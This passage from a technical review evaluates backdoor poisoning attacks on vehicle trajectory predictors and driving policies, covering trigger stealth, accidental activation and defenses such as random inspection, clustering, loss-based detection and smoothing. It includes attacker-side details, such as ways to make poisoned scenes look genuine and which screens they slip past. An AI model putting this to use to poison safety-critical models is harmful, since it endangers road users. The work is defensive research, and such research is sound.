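Unpoisoned predictors also forecast poorly on bent roads, so poor forecasts there don't prove poisoning either. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) tested AutoBot and Wayformer on the scene-bending benchmark. On nuScenes, AutoBot's off-road score rose from 1.93 on the original roads to 4.69 on the bent ones, and Wayformer's rose from 2.73 to 8.89. On Argoverse 2, Wayformer's score grew sixfold. A training penalty for leaving the road lowered both models' scores on bent roads, but they remained higher than on the original roads.

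Having to bend lanes also limits who could use the attack. Someone staging a drive in front of a recording car can't bend the road, and annotators who draw boxes around vehicles don't normally edit the map. The realistic attacker is someone who distributes a modified dataset or controls the map files.

### Replications and code

No independent group appears to have replicated the attack, and the proceedings record doesn't link to any code. The closest later study, *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors*, uses hand-designed triggers, so it doesn't test the bent lanes or the aligned gradients.

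The paper doesn't make clear which of the three accounts of a poisoned scene produced its results, so an evaluator who rebuilds the attack will have to try more than one. The most useful control would be a random, drivable path change of the same size as the trigger. If the poisoned model also fails on that, the poison has made it fragile to small path changes in general, and searching for one specific trigger would be the wrong approach.

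## Judging whether a trigger would pass unnoticed

A backdoor can go unnoticed in at least four ways, and an attack can succeed at one and fail at another. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, for example, call their poisoned scenes stealthy because the bent lanes make a false future trajectory look normal.

| Sense of stealth | Who might notice | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The clean error stays normal | The developer, during validation | Compare with unpoisoned models, overall and on difficult scenes |
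| Someone can drive the maneuver without drawing attention | Other drivers, or people reviewing footage | Check physical limits, compare with recorded traffic, and have people drive it |
| Ordinary traffic doesn't set it off | Test drivers, later customers | Run the model on natural occurrences and near misses |
| The poisoned scenes look normal | Data reviewers or screening software | Mix poisoned and untouched scenes and count how many the reviewers or software find |

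In image classifiers, a backdoor attack can do well on one measure of stealth and badly on another. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, tested ten backdoor attacks on four datasets. They measured how much each trigger changes the image, how far triggered images lie from clean ones in the network's internal representations, and how much the backdoor depends on a few parts of the network. No family of attacks scored well on all three.

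The same paper also found that a failed attack can look stealthy. At a 5% poisoning rate, BppAttack worked on 73.6% of triggered images from the Imagenette dataset, and the distance between the network's internal representations of triggered and clean images was 1.34. At a 0.3% poisoning rate, the distance fell to 0.04, but the attack worked on only 1% of images. A stealth score therefore means little without the same model's attack success rate.

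Some of these attacks use a weaker trigger in training than at test time. In the Narcissus attack on small images, the largest change to any pixel was three times as large at test time as in training. Someone attacking a trajectory predictor could poison the data with gentle braking and then brake harder on the road, so an evaluator should judge whether both maneuvers would pass unnoticed.

### Driving the maneuver

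Messaoud and colleagues and Pourkeshavarz and colleagues both restrict their triggers to paths that a car can drive, but a path can meet that limit and still look odd, for example if the car weaves within its lane. *DTP-Attack* argues that limits set by hand don't capture real vehicle dynamics well.

A better check is to compare the maneuver with recorded traffic on the same kind of road and see how often drivers brake that hard, or leave that gap, when nothing ahead forces them to. The braking trigger, for example, is physically possible for a car, but on an open road it would alarm the driver behind.

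The evaluator also needs to know whether the trigger maneuver still sets off the backdoor when a person drives it. Some evidence comes from face recognition, where *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports that, for models trained on photographs with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas, real ones worked about as well as the digital ones. To test a predictor, the evaluator could have several people drive the maneuver on a closed track and feed their recorded trajectories to the poisoned model. No one has published such a test.

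### Specifying a trigger with two cars

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (NeurIPS 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on accidental activation, from an attack on driving policies. The policy controls one car, the ego car, in the driving simulator MetaDrive. It receives 259 numbers, including the ego car's speed and heading, the direction of the next checkpoint and the distances to objects within 50 m. It outputs steering and throttle rather than predicted trajectories, so the results apply to predictors only by analogy.

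The policy learns by offline reinforcement learning, meaning that it learns from recorded driving in which each action has a reward attached. The researchers tried three triggers:

- Two cars pass the ego car together, one on each side.
- One car passes on one side while another overtakes.
- One car brakes suddenly ahead and to the left while another overtakes.

They define these in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. For the first trigger, let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be small squares ahead of the ego car in the lanes on either side. The trigger is

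$$\Phi=\phi_1\wedge\phi_2,\qquad \phi_i=\mathbf{F}_{[t_s,\,t_e]}\big(\text{car } i \text{ is inside } R_i\big)$$

The operator $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some moment in the time window from $t_s$ to $t_e$", and $\wedge$ means "and". Both cars have to reach their squares within the window, so they must coordinate more closely when it is shorter. The operator $\mathbf{G}$ means "throughout the window" and can require a car to stay in an area or keep out of it.

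Software can also score how nearly a drive satisfies the formula. In the usual method, a car's score is its best margin during the window, which is positive inside the square and negative outside. When the formula joins the two cars' conditions with "and", the drive's score is the lower of the two. If the left car gets 0.3 m inside its square and the right car gets no closer than 8 m to its own, the drive scores −8 and is not a trigger.

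A program generates the trigger paths by picking starting positions and speeds, simulating the drive and scoring it. In the simulation, rule-based driver models steer the attacking cars, keep a safe distance and overtake when there is room. If the score isn't positive, the program changes the starting values at random and tries again. In the successful drives, the attacker replaces the ego car's action with a sudden left turn or sudden braking, and gives the new action a high reward.

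### Results in the simulator

The researchers poisoned 10% of the data and counted the missions in which the ego car failed to reach its destination safely, over 100 drives per setting. These are the results for the sudden left turn:

| Map | Trigger | Clean policy | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Two cars pass together | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | Pass and overtake | 0% | 0% | 100% |
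| | Brake and overtake | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Medium | Two cars pass together | 23% | 15% | 100% |
| | Pass and overtake | 23% | 21% | 89% |
| | Brake and overtake | 23% | 34% | 73% |
| Hard | Two cars pass together | 18% | 33% | 100% |
| | Pass and overtake | 18% | 29% | 100% |
| | Brake and overtake | 18% | 21% | 56% |

The triggers clearly work, since 56% to 100% of missions fail when one appears. The trigger that needs the most complex coordination does worst on every map.

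Whether the attack passes the first check, a normal clean error, depends on what the developer measures. On the hard map without the trigger, the policy poisoned with the first trigger earned an average reward of 268, against 267 for the clean policy, but it failed 33% of missions, while the clean policy failed 18%. With 100 drives each, that gap in failure rate is probably too large to be chance, although on the medium map the poisoned policy failed less often than the clean one. A developer who checked only the average reward would see no problem on either map.

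Behavior cloning, the method most similar to trajectory prediction, was the hardest to attack reliably. It ignores rewards and learns to copy the recorded action, much as a predictor learns to reproduce the recorded future. On the hard map, the cloned policy failed 31% of missions with the trigger and 35% without it, so the trigger had no visible effect. On the easy map, the trigger raised failures from 33% to 90%. The cloned policies drove poorly even before the attack, which makes the comparison less certain.

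### Teaching the model to ignore near misses

The researchers add as many near-miss drives as poisoned ones to keep the policy from learning too broad a rule. The ego car keeps its correct action in the near misses, so the policy can lower its training error only by learning what separates the two groups.

To test this for the first two triggers, the researchers showed the policies similar but harmless traffic. Near-miss training reduced the share of missions that failed from 78–100% to at most 13%, and the triggers still worked.

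The remaining failures may not be accidental activations. Clean policies failed 18% to 23% of ordinary missions on the two harder maps, so a clean policy might also have a 13% failure rate. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which figures belong to the medium map and which to the hard one, but the ranges are the same either way.

There are two reasons to expect worse results in real traffic. First, the researchers generated the test traffic with the same vehicle settings as the near-miss examples, so the policy faced near misses of a kind it had already seen. Second, they used only drives that scored −15 or lower, which missed by a wide margin if the score is in meters, as seems likely. The published algorithm also requires *every* attacking car to miss by that much, which would exclude a scene where one car passes on cue and the other arrives late. The main text instead describes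 a single score for the whole drive, which would include such a scene.

Closer near misses make the trigger less reliable because the policy has to tell apart scenes that look almost the same. Raising the limit from −15 to −10 on the easy map reduced failures from 100% to 91% under the first trigger and from 90% to 79% under the third.

This method may not work for some distinctions. The researchers wanted a backdoor that reacted only to cars passing at 60 mph, but it fired at speeds from 25 to 80 mph. Adding near misses, in which cars passed at other speeds, didn't fix this. An evaluator should therefore vary the speed, timing and distance of the maneuver separately and record where the backdoor stops responding, because it may respond to a much wider range of maneuvers than the trigger's definition covers.

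In image recognition, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of accidental activation. The false positive rate counts activations by objects that merely resemble the trigger. The suspicion rate counts activations by the real trigger on inputs the attacker did not mean to affect. In trajectory prediction, this would happen if a car braking behind the target, as the trigger, also changed the forecasts for vehicles in the next lane. The researchers consider the suspicion rate more important for stealth, and add that no attacker can anticipate every false trigger in the real world.

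### How often would traffic set it off?

The two-car triggers occur in NGSIM, a US government collection of vehicle tracks recorded in 2005 and 2006 on freeways and city streets. Cars passed another car on both sides at once in 0.130% of all passing events, and the other two triggers occurred in 0.100% and 0.065%.

These are shares of passing events rather than driving time. The last two figures are also weak evidence because the researchers divided by the same number of passing events and used much simpler patterns than the triggers. For the braking trigger, they only checked whether a car stayed about 50 feet (15 m) ahead for three seconds, which requires no braking or overtaking.

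Even the first figure is less reassuring than it looks. The expected number of accidental activations is

$$N = H \times r \times f \times a$$

where $H$ is the hours driven, $r$ the passing events per hour, $f$ the share of them that fit the pattern, and $a$ the share of those that set off the backdoor. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 automated vehicles each drive 8 hours a day and experience 20 passing events an hour, or 160,000 a day in total. Suppose also that 5% of these events are near misses:

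| Traffic | Events a day | Share that sets it off | Activations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 208 | 100% | 208 |
| Near misses, without near-miss training | 8,000 | 100% | 8,000 |
| Near misses, with near-miss training | 8,000 | up to 10% | up to 800 |

Near misses could matter more than the trigger itself, even after training against them. The developer would also probably find this backdoor before release. Ten test vehicles would drive 560 hours in one week and meet the exact trigger about 15 times, and 15 sudden swerves to the left would attract attention. To expect less than one activation in that week, the attacker needs a pattern that makes up less than 0.009% of passing events, which is about 15 times rarer than the two-car pass.

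A poisoned predictor would have more accidental activations, because it forecasts many vehicles at once and any of them could be the target. With ten targets in view, each passed as often as the ego car, the test week would contain about 150 triggers. But each activation would be harder to notice, because the same week would produce about 40 million forecasts if the predictor runs twice a second, and clean predictors often make large errors. The developer might notice only the cases in which the planner brakes or swerves. An evaluator counting accidental activations should therefore compare forecasts with those of an unpoisoned model on the same traffic, instead of waiting for visible driving errors.

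### Using a real recording as the false future

*BadDreamer*, the attack on a video world model, hides the false future by using real footage. The attackers add the delivery rider to four frames of a nuScenes clip and leave the next four, which show an empty road, as the camera recorded them. They match the rider's size and lighting to each scene, including in rain and darkness, and make the rider larger as it approaches.

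The poisoned model passed the usual quality checks. It scored 22.8 on a standard measure of how closely generated frames resemble real ones, where lower is better, compared with 29.5 for a model trained the same way on clean data. Its path error on clean scenes was also slightly lower. When the attackers halved the poisoning rate to 2.5%, the rider vanished and the car drove on in 70.0% of cases, down from 86.2%. The clean model made both errors in 12.5% of cases.

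The blue rider and the yellow bicycle set off the double error in 25% to 31% of cases. Part of that may be ordinary error that the clean model also makes, but the clean model's rate was measured with the yellow-helmeted rider, so the comparison is rough. Most of the percentages in the main results are multiples of one eightieth, which suggests about 80 test clips. With a sample that size, the 86.2% could be off by up to eight points either way.

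Each half of a poisoned clip looks normal, but the halves don't fit together, because a rider who approaches in the fourth frame is gone in the fifth. A reviewer who plays the whole clip could notice this, and so could a program that tracks objects from frame to frame. The attackers also edited only the front camera's images, so the lidar recording of the same moment would contain no rider.

An attacker could avoid this problem in trajectory data by choosing suitable scenes instead of editing the target's future track. To link a braking car to a right turn, the attacker would pick scenes where the target really turns right and add a car braking behind it. The target's track would be genuine, and the added car would look like ordinary traffic unless someone checked the original sensor data. The attacker could use only responses that already occur often enough in the data, which rules out the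 braking response that Messaoud and colleagues designed to be rare. The model might also learn a weaker link, because it can often predict a real turn from the lane and the target's speed without the trigger. No one has tested this attack on a trajectory predictor.

### Do the poisoned scenes look normal?

There is little evidence that poisoned trajectory data looks normal. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues limit the paths and lanes in their attack to keep poisoned scenes looking normal, but their main paper reports no test of whether people can pick those scenes out. Messaoud and colleagues assume that a person who inspects a poisoned scene will recognize it. Both could be right, since the two attacks disguise their scenes to very different degrees, but neither group measured whether people notice them.

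The researchers who designed the two-car triggers compared their poisoned and clean datasets by plotting the total reward of each drive against its total cost, a measure of unsafe driving. The plots look much alike, but they differ slightly among drives with low reward and low cost because poisoned drives tend to be short. This test is weak because two totals per drive contain no information about how the surrounding cars moved, so a large group of identical maneuvers could go unnoticed.

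A stronger test would give reviewers a mixture of poisoned and untouched scenes without telling them the trigger. If 20 of 200 scenes are poisoned and a reviewer marks 20 at random, two will be correct on average. A reviewer who gets 12 of the 20 right has clearly noticed something. The evaluator should repeat the test with groups of scenes, because a maneuver that looks harmless in one scene may look strange when it appears in thirty.

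### Rare maneuvers are easier to learn and easier to find

Rare maneuvers worked best as triggers in Messaoud and colleagues' tests, and ordinary cars seldom set them off. But outlier screening targets rare behavior, and a defender could look for such triggers with the same clustering that produced the slow-fast-slow trigger.

Poisoning also makes the maneuver more common. If one in 500 nuScenes training examples (about 64) naturally contains the trigger, poisoning 5% of the data makes the maneuver about 26 times as common. A program that searches for isolated outliers may miss the planted examples because they form a large group. A program that compares the frequency of each maneuver with trusted traffic from the same city has a better chance of finding them, but it would need a trusted dataset large enough to contain rare maneuvers, which a developer may not have.

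Triggers that combine ordinary movements are harder to screen for. When two cars pass together, each one drives normally and only the coincidence is unusual, so a program that examines one track at a time will find nothing. Examining pairs takes much more work and produces many more false alarms. A scene with 20 vehicles contains 190 pairs, so a training set the size of nuScenes would contain about 6 million pairs if every scene were that busy. Flagging the strangest 0.1% would leave about 6,000 pairs for someone to review.

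In the face-recognition study, real objects such as sunglasses activated many of the same neurons as clean photographs, probably because such objects already occur in ordinary pictures. A trigger made of common driving maneuvers might also activate many of the same neurons as clean driving data.

Blending in can make the attack less reliable. Tajalli and colleagues tested Adap-Patch, an attack that aims to keep triggered images close to clean ones inside the network. At 5% poisoning on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, it succeeded on 30.1% of triggered images, while a plain patch succeeded on all of them. At 0.3% poisoning, Adap-Patch succeeded on 92.2%, so the loss isn't inevitable. An evaluator could measure this trade-off for trajectories by making one maneuver gradually more common in the clean data and recording the attack's success, its accidental activations and its rank in an outlier screen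 at each step.

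## Screening the training data for poisoned scenes

An evaluator who has the training data can check it for poisoned scenes before anyone trains on it. The least demanding checks compare the data with its source or have a person look at scenes. Other checks require at least one training run on the suspect data, because they need the resulting model. A few training methods skip detection and try to keep the model from learning the trigger.

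### Comparing the data with its source

If the publisher still distributes the original dataset, the evaluator can rebuild every scene from it and compare the positions with those in the training data. After the evaluator undoes any change of coordinates, the two copies of an unaltered scene should agree to within rounding. An added trigger vehicle would appear as a car that the original doesn't contain, and a braking response would appear as a target that stops many meters short of its original position. The comparison would also find changes to a past path that are too small for a reviewer to see.

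If the original data is unavailable, the evaluator can compare the scenes with each other. Scenes cut from one recording overlap in time, so several can show the same car at the same moment. An attacker who edits 5% of the scenes at random leaves most of the overlapping ones unchanged, so the edited and unedited scenes give different positions for the car. To avoid this, the attacker has to edit all the overlapping scenes in the same way. The check requires vehicle identifiers or shared coordinates, and a converted dataset may have neither.

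If an annotator poisoned the original data, the evaluator has to check the annotations against the sensor recordings. The box around a real car nearby should contain lidar points that move with the box. An invented car's box would contain none, and if the annotator falsified a real car's future path, the car's points would not follow the box. Distant and hidden cars return few points, so the evaluator would need to limit this check to vehicles in plain view to avoid false alarms. The check also requires the raw recordings, which a forecasting dataset may not include. Staged driving passes all of these checks because the recorded events happened.

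Neither Messaoud and colleagues nor Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested a comparison with source data, so there are no error rates to cite for it.

Generating extra training data is a poor substitute for tracing the source. Some researchers have suggested that synthetic data cleans a dataset, because a generator mostly reproduces common features and the poison is rare. Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, using 3D shapes of single objects and a classifier that distinguished two kinds. The poison carried over into the generated shapes and still disrupted the classifier. Traffic scenes are very different data, but a generator trained on poisoned scenes could also reproduce the link between trigger and response.

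### Inspecting random scenes

The simplest check that needs no original is to draw scenes at random and look at them. It is also the standard that any cleverer check has to beat. Let $p$ be the poisoning rate and $r$ the share of poisoned scenes that the inspector recognizes on sight. The chance of finding nothing in $n$ scenes is $(1-pr)^n$, so a 99% chance of finding at least one poisoned scene requires

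$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-pr)}$$

At a 5% poisoning rate and with a perfect inspector, 90 scenes are enough, because $0.95^{90}$ is just under 0.01. The number grows quickly when the poison is rarer or harder to recognize:

| Poisoning rate | Inspector recognizes all | Recognizes half | Recognizes one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 182 | 919 |
| 1% | 459 | 919 | 4,603 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 9,209 | about 46,000 |

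At 20 seconds per scene, reviewing 90 scenes takes half an hour, 459 takes two and a half hours, and 4,603 takes about 26 hours. The last entry in the table is larger than the nuScenes training set. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, that training set would contain 32 poisoned scenes, and a reviewer who recognizes one in ten poisoned scenes would miss all 32 about 3% of the time, even after looking at every scene.

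The formula assumes that the inspector never marks a clean scene as suspicious. Suppose the poisoning rate is 1%, the inspector recognizes half the poisoned scenes, and 2% of clean scenes also look odd. Among 919 scenes, the inspector would mark about 5 poisoned ones and 18 clean ones. A single odd scene is therefore weak evidence of poisoning, and the inspector needs to check whether several of the marked scenes share a maneuver.

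The inspection work also depends on how the number of poisoned scenes an attack needs grows with the dataset. If about 1,600 are enough at any dataset size, as results on language models suggest is possible, a company with 10 million scenes would face a poisoning rate of 0.016%. A perfect inspector would then need to check about 28,800 scenes.

### Futures that leave the road

Software can use the map to flag every scene in which the target's recorded future leaves the road. Messaoud and colleagues tested this on the poisoned data for their combined trigger, a car braking behind the target. With the right-turn response, the share of flagged scenes rose from 5% in clean data to 9% at a 10% poisoning rate and about 17% at 30%. With the braking response, it fell to 4% and 3% at the same poisoning rates.

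The figures for the turn are consistent if about 45% of the turned futures leave the road. At a 10% poisoning rate, the clean scenes contribute $0.9 \times 5\% = 4.5\%$ and the poisoned ones $0.1 \times 45\% = 4.5\%$, for a total of 9%. At 30%, the two parts are 3.5% and 13.5%, for a total of 17%. More braking poison lowers the off-road share because a braked target stays on its recorded path and covers less of it, so it has fewer chances to leave the road than the real car had.

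The total is a weak signal at realistic rates. By the same arithmetic, 1% poison would raise the share from 5% to 5.4%, and two clean datasets from different cities could easily differ by more. The flagged scenes themselves are more useful, because the poison is concentrated in them. If 45% of the turned futures leave the road at any poisoning rate, a perfect inspector would need to look at these numbers of scenes:

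| Poisoning rate | Scenes flagged | Share of flagged scenes that are poisoned | Flagged scenes to inspect | Random scenes to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 50% | 7 | 44 |
| 5% | 7% | 32% | 12 | 90 |
| 1% | 5.4% | 8% | 53 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 5.04% | 0.9% | 514 | 4,603 |

The check takes almost no compute, so an evaluator should start by inspecting the scenes it flags and then inspect more chosen at random. It misses the poisoned scenes if the attacker chooses a response that stays on the road, such as braking.

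It also fails against the bent lanes of Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, because the false futures stay on the altered road. Running the check on a trusted map avoids this. In their settings, a lane point at distance $s$ past the start of the bend moves sideways by

$$f(s) = 5.75\,\big(1-\cos(2\pi \cdot 0.015\, s)\big)$$

If the units are meters, the shift peaks at 11.5 m, roughly three lane widths, about 33 m into the bend. Many false futures that follow such a bend would probably lie off the road or in the wrong lane on the original map.

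### Clustering the recorded futures

Clustering is meant to group similar futures so that an inspector has fewer scenes to check. Messaoud and colleagues used k-means, which assigns each trajectory to the nearest of $k$ centers, moves each center to the mean of its group and repeats. They applied it to the recorded futures of 9,041 nuScenes scenes, some of them poisoned, and calculated how many scenes an inspector would have to check in each cluster. If half of a cluster is poisoned, checking seven scenes gives a 99% chance of finding the poison, because the chance that all seven are clean is $0.5^7 \approx 0.008$. If 90% is poisoned, two scenes are enough.

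They report that inspecting fewer than 200 scenes is enough at a 5% poisoning rate, and they call clustering a promising aid. But random inspection needs only 90 scenes at that rate. Their calculation uses the true share of poison in each cluster, which a real inspector doesn't know, so the inspector would have to inspect the same number of scenes in every cluster, including those with no poison.

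Whether clustering saves work depends on the number of clusters and the share of scenes in the poisoned cluster that are poisoned. With 20 clusters, one of them half poisoned, the inspector looks at seven scenes in each, or 140 in all. That is more than random inspection needs at a 5% poisoning rate but fewer than the 459 scenes it needs at 1%. With 100 clusters the total is 700, which is fewer than random inspection needs only at rates below about 0.65%. So clustering could help most at low rates, which the study didn't test.

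K-means is also least likely to isolate the poison at low poisoning rates. At 0.1%, nuScenes would contain 32 poisoned scenes, which could make up half of a cluster only if it had just 32 clean scenes. With 20 clusters, the average cluster has about 1,600 scenes. A method that looks for small, dense groups might find the poisoned scenes more reliably, but it would also flag clean scenes with rare maneuvers.

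The two responses in this test also made clustering easier, because the researchers chose them to differ from the futures already in the dataset. Clustering the futures would not reveal an attack that adds a trigger vehicle to scenes with genuine right turns. The evaluator would have to cluster the past tracks of the surrounding vehicles instead.

Messaoud and colleagues changed their verdict in a 2024 conference version of the paper. They write in the abstract that off-road detection, masking and clustering all fail to beat manual inspection of random samples. This is consistent with the arithmetic for clustering at 5%, though the off-road figures suggest an exception for the turn response. The conference version has no section on defenses to support the new verdict, and its conclusion still recommends off-road checks and clustering. The arithmetic is the better guide until someone publishes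 the comparison.

### Examining a trained model's hidden layers

If inspecting the scenes finds nothing, the evaluator can train a model on the suspect data and examine its hidden activations, the numbers a layer produces for each scene. A backdoored network may process poisoned scenes differently from clean ones, so the poisoned scenes' activations might form a separate group.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues checked whether poisoned scenes form a separate group in the representations of the predictor AgentFormer. They plotted clean and poisoned scenes with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep neighbors together. The two kinds of scene overlapped, and the researchers concluded that methods of this type can't detect their attack.

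The plot is weak evidence for that conclusion. It covers one model, and the researchers didn't run a detector, so they report no detection rate. A t-SNE plot can also hide a difference that exists in the full set of dimensions. In image classification, for example, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) plotted the training losses of poisoned and clean images with t-SNE in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, and the two were heavily mixed. After they transformed the same losses mathematically, the two kinds separated almost completely.

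The poisoned scenes may also share no feature that separates them from clean ones. The paper describes its attack in three ways, and in two of them the poisoned scenes don't contain the trigger. Nothing would then lead the model to group those scenes together, and the backdoor would show up only in scenes with the altered past path. An evaluator who poisons a dataset as a test knows which scenes are poisoned, and could train a linear classifier to separate them by their activations. If the classifier fails on scenes it wasn't trained on, inspecting the hidden layers is unlikely to work. If it succeeds, a detector might find the same difference without being told which scenes are poisoned.

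The two best-known detectors of this kind need training data that is divided into classes. Spectral signatures takes all the training images with one label, finds the direction in which their activations vary most, and removes the images that lie farthest along it. Activation clustering splits the images with one label into two groups and flags a group as suspect if it is small and tight. Both work because a poisoned image labeled "stop sign" is usually a picture of something else, so the images with that label are of two kinds. According to Gao and colleagues, spectral signatures also requires the defender to know the poisoning rate to decide how many images to remove.

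Trajectory prediction has no class labels to group examples by. An evaluator could instead group the recorded futures by maneuver, such as stopping, going straight and turning right, and run activation clustering inside each group. But this could fail for rare maneuvers. Suppose nuScenes contained 1,600 genuine right turns and an attacker added 1,609 poisoned ones, which is 5% of the training set. The poison would make up about half of the right-turn group, and a method that suspects the smaller cluster might remove the genuine turns. No one has tested this adaptation on a poisoned predictor.

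Newer detectors haven't dropped the requirement:

- *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes activation clustering as a method that works class by class and needs no trusted clean data.
- *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) goes through the labels one at a time, estimates which examples with that label are malicious and then decides whether the class is poisoned.
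- *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* relies on differences between clean and poisoned samples within the attacker's target class.
- *SCR* (2026), published in November 2026, assumes class labels, a single target class and a small set of labeled clean examples.

### Recording the loss of each scene

Training loss is easier to adapt from classifiers to trajectory predictors, because every model has one. It measures how far the model's output is from the recorded answer, whether that is a class or a path. Most training code averages the loss over many examples, but a developer can store it for each scene after every epoch (a full pass through the data).

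Gao and colleagues built a detector named Telltale on this idea. The "trajectory" in their paper's title is the sequence of losses that one example has over the epochs, and has nothing to do with vehicles. The detector works in four steps:

1. Train a model in the usual way, store every example's loss at every epoch, and discard the epochs before the validation loss levels off.
2. Compress each remaining sequence with a small neural network to reduce noise.
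3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the sequence by how strongly it fluctuates at each frequency.
4. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions and doesn't need to be told how many there are.

Telltale needs no class labels, no clean data and no estimate of the poisoning rate. On images with common triggers, it found 97% to 99.9% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the clean ones. But when the researchers replaced its clustering method, DBSCAN, with two-cluster k-means, it flagged about half of the images in a clean dataset.

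They also tested a regression task in which a network estimates a person's age from a photograph. They put a white square in the corner of 1% of the 4,113 training images, about 41 photographs, and changed the age label on each to 50. Telltale found all of them and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the rest, or about two images.

Training data is harder to screen for path prediction than for age prediction, because every poisoned photograph had the same trigger and the same age label, while a braking response depends on each target's speed and path. Winner-takes-all training adds another difficulty. If one of the model's forecasts learns the attacker's response, a poisoned scene could have a loss similar to that of a well-predicted clean scene. Gao and colleagues showed that the method can work on models that don't predict classes, but they did not test any model that forecasts a sequence, so we don't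 know whether it works on traffic.

An evaluator should not assume that poisoned examples have unusually low losses. Anti-backdoor learning, covered in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, isolates low-loss examples early in training and later makes the model unlearn them. The first step does not require the data to have classes. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, images poisoned by the clean-label attack Narcissus had higher losses than clean ones, and images poisoned by an attack that worked only on one class often did too. Scenes poisoned with the braking response may also have higher losses, since AutoBot never learned to reproduce that response exactly.

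The false alarms would matter more for traffic than for photographs. On a dataset with no poison, Telltale flagged 1.24% of the images, a rate that would flag about 400 scenes in nuScenes. In two of the poisoned datasets, the model also misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale flagged. The equivalent traffic scenes would be unusual maneuvers, and a predictor trained without them is likely to predict them less accurately. The evaluator should therefore inspect the flagged scenes before deleting any.

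Flagging could make that inspection much shorter. If Telltale found 95% of the poison in nuScenes at a 1% poisoning rate and wrongly flagged 1.24% of the clean scenes, about 306 of the 701 flagged scenes would be poisoned. An inspector who made no mistakes would need to look at nine of the flagged scenes instead of 459 random ones. The detection and false-alarm rates come from images and may be much worse for trajectories, but flagging would still greatly shorten the inspection even if the detector were far less accurate.

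Attackers can also design poison to avoid detection. Gao and colleagues tested an attack that adds extra examples with the trigger and the correct answer, which blurs the difference between clean and poisoned examples inside the network. Telltale still found 95.3% of the poison, with 2% false alarms. However, other researchers had designed that attack to evade hidden-layer detectors, so the test doesn't show how well Telltale works against an attacker who knows that the defender will examine losses.

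*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) raises the same concern for models that output numbers. Its attack optimizes the poison both to harm the model and to avoid detection, and it gets past existing defenses. The paper proposes a defense called BayesClean, which uses a Bayesian model's uncertainty to decide which training points to reject, and reports that it detects such poison better than existing defenses. The work deals mainly with linear regression and with attacks that raise the error everywhere, so it offers little direct evidence about backdoors. It does suggest that testing a detector only against attackers who don't try to avoid detection will overstate how well it works.

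### Smoothing the tracks

When detection fails, a developer can change the data or the training so that the trigger is harder to learn. For example, smoothing averages each recorded position with those just before and after it. This should remove the small, jerky changes that an optimizer makes to a path.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues smoothed the training data for the predictor HiVT, with these results:

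| Training data | Clean error, ADE (m) | Error with trigger, ADE (m) | tCA | tASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 0.66 | – | – | – |
| Unpoisoned, smoothed | 0.78 | – | – | – |
| Poisoned, with bent lanes | 0.75 | 3.67 | 95.30% | 91.11% |
| Poisoned, with bent lanes, smoothed | 2.18 | 2.94 | 74.24% | 88.39% |
| Poisoned, without bent lanes, smoothed | 2.41 | 2.61 | 70.67% | 64.12% |

Smoothing barely reduced the attack's success when bent lanes disguised the poison. Without the disguise, tASR fell to 64.12%, which the researchers take as proof that the disguise works. However, the table has no result for undisguised poison without smoothing, which is needed to settle the question. The attack also optimizes the bends to plant the backdoor, so removing them may weaken it even without smoothing. The paper gives the drop as 24.73 points, but the difference between 91.11% and 64.12% is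 26.99 points, so at least one of the printed numbers is wrong.

The clean errors may be more useful to a defender than the success rates. Smoothing raised the error of an unpoisoned HiVT by 0.12 m and that of the poisoned one by 1.43 m. The researchers play this down by noting that tCA fell by 21.06 points and subtracting the 18.18% by which smoothing hurts an unpoisoned model. The first number is a change in the share of scenes and the second is a relative change in error, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. A developer could train once on the original data and once on smoothed data, and treat a tripled error as a reason to investigate. This is one result from one model, and someone would have to check that smoothing never raises the error as much on clean datasets.

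Smoothing is unlikely to stop a hand-designed braking trigger. For a car that brakes at a constant rate $a$, the average of three positions recorded $h$ seconds apart differs from the middle position by $ah^2/3$. At 5 m/s² and the half-second time steps of nuScenes, every averaged position moves back by 0.42 m, so the braking curve keeps its shape and the model can still learn it.

Defenders can also smooth the response instead of the trigger. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, the defender averaged the recorded actions of the policy-controlled car, three steps at a time, and left the trigger vehicles unchanged. When the attacker wanted sudden braking, the share of failed missions with the trigger present fell from 100% to between 21% and 31%, close to the 18% to 23% failure rate of clean policies on the two harder maps. When the attacker wanted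 a sudden left turn, the failure rate stayed at 100%. The researchers suggest that a turn combines steering and speed in a way that smoothing doesn't undo. For a trajectory predictor, the equivalent would be to smooth the recorded futures, which might blur an abrupt response but would leave a gradual one almost unchanged.

### Hiding vehicles or parts of their past

Another option is to hide some of the input during training so that the model can't rely on any single vehicle or movement. Messaoud and colleagues tested three versions on AutoBot with the combined trigger. The table gives the effect on ADE:

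| What training hides | Unpoisoned model's clean error | Distance to the response, 10% poison | Distance to the response, 30% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past positions except the last | 0.02 m higher | 2 m higher | 0.3 m higher |
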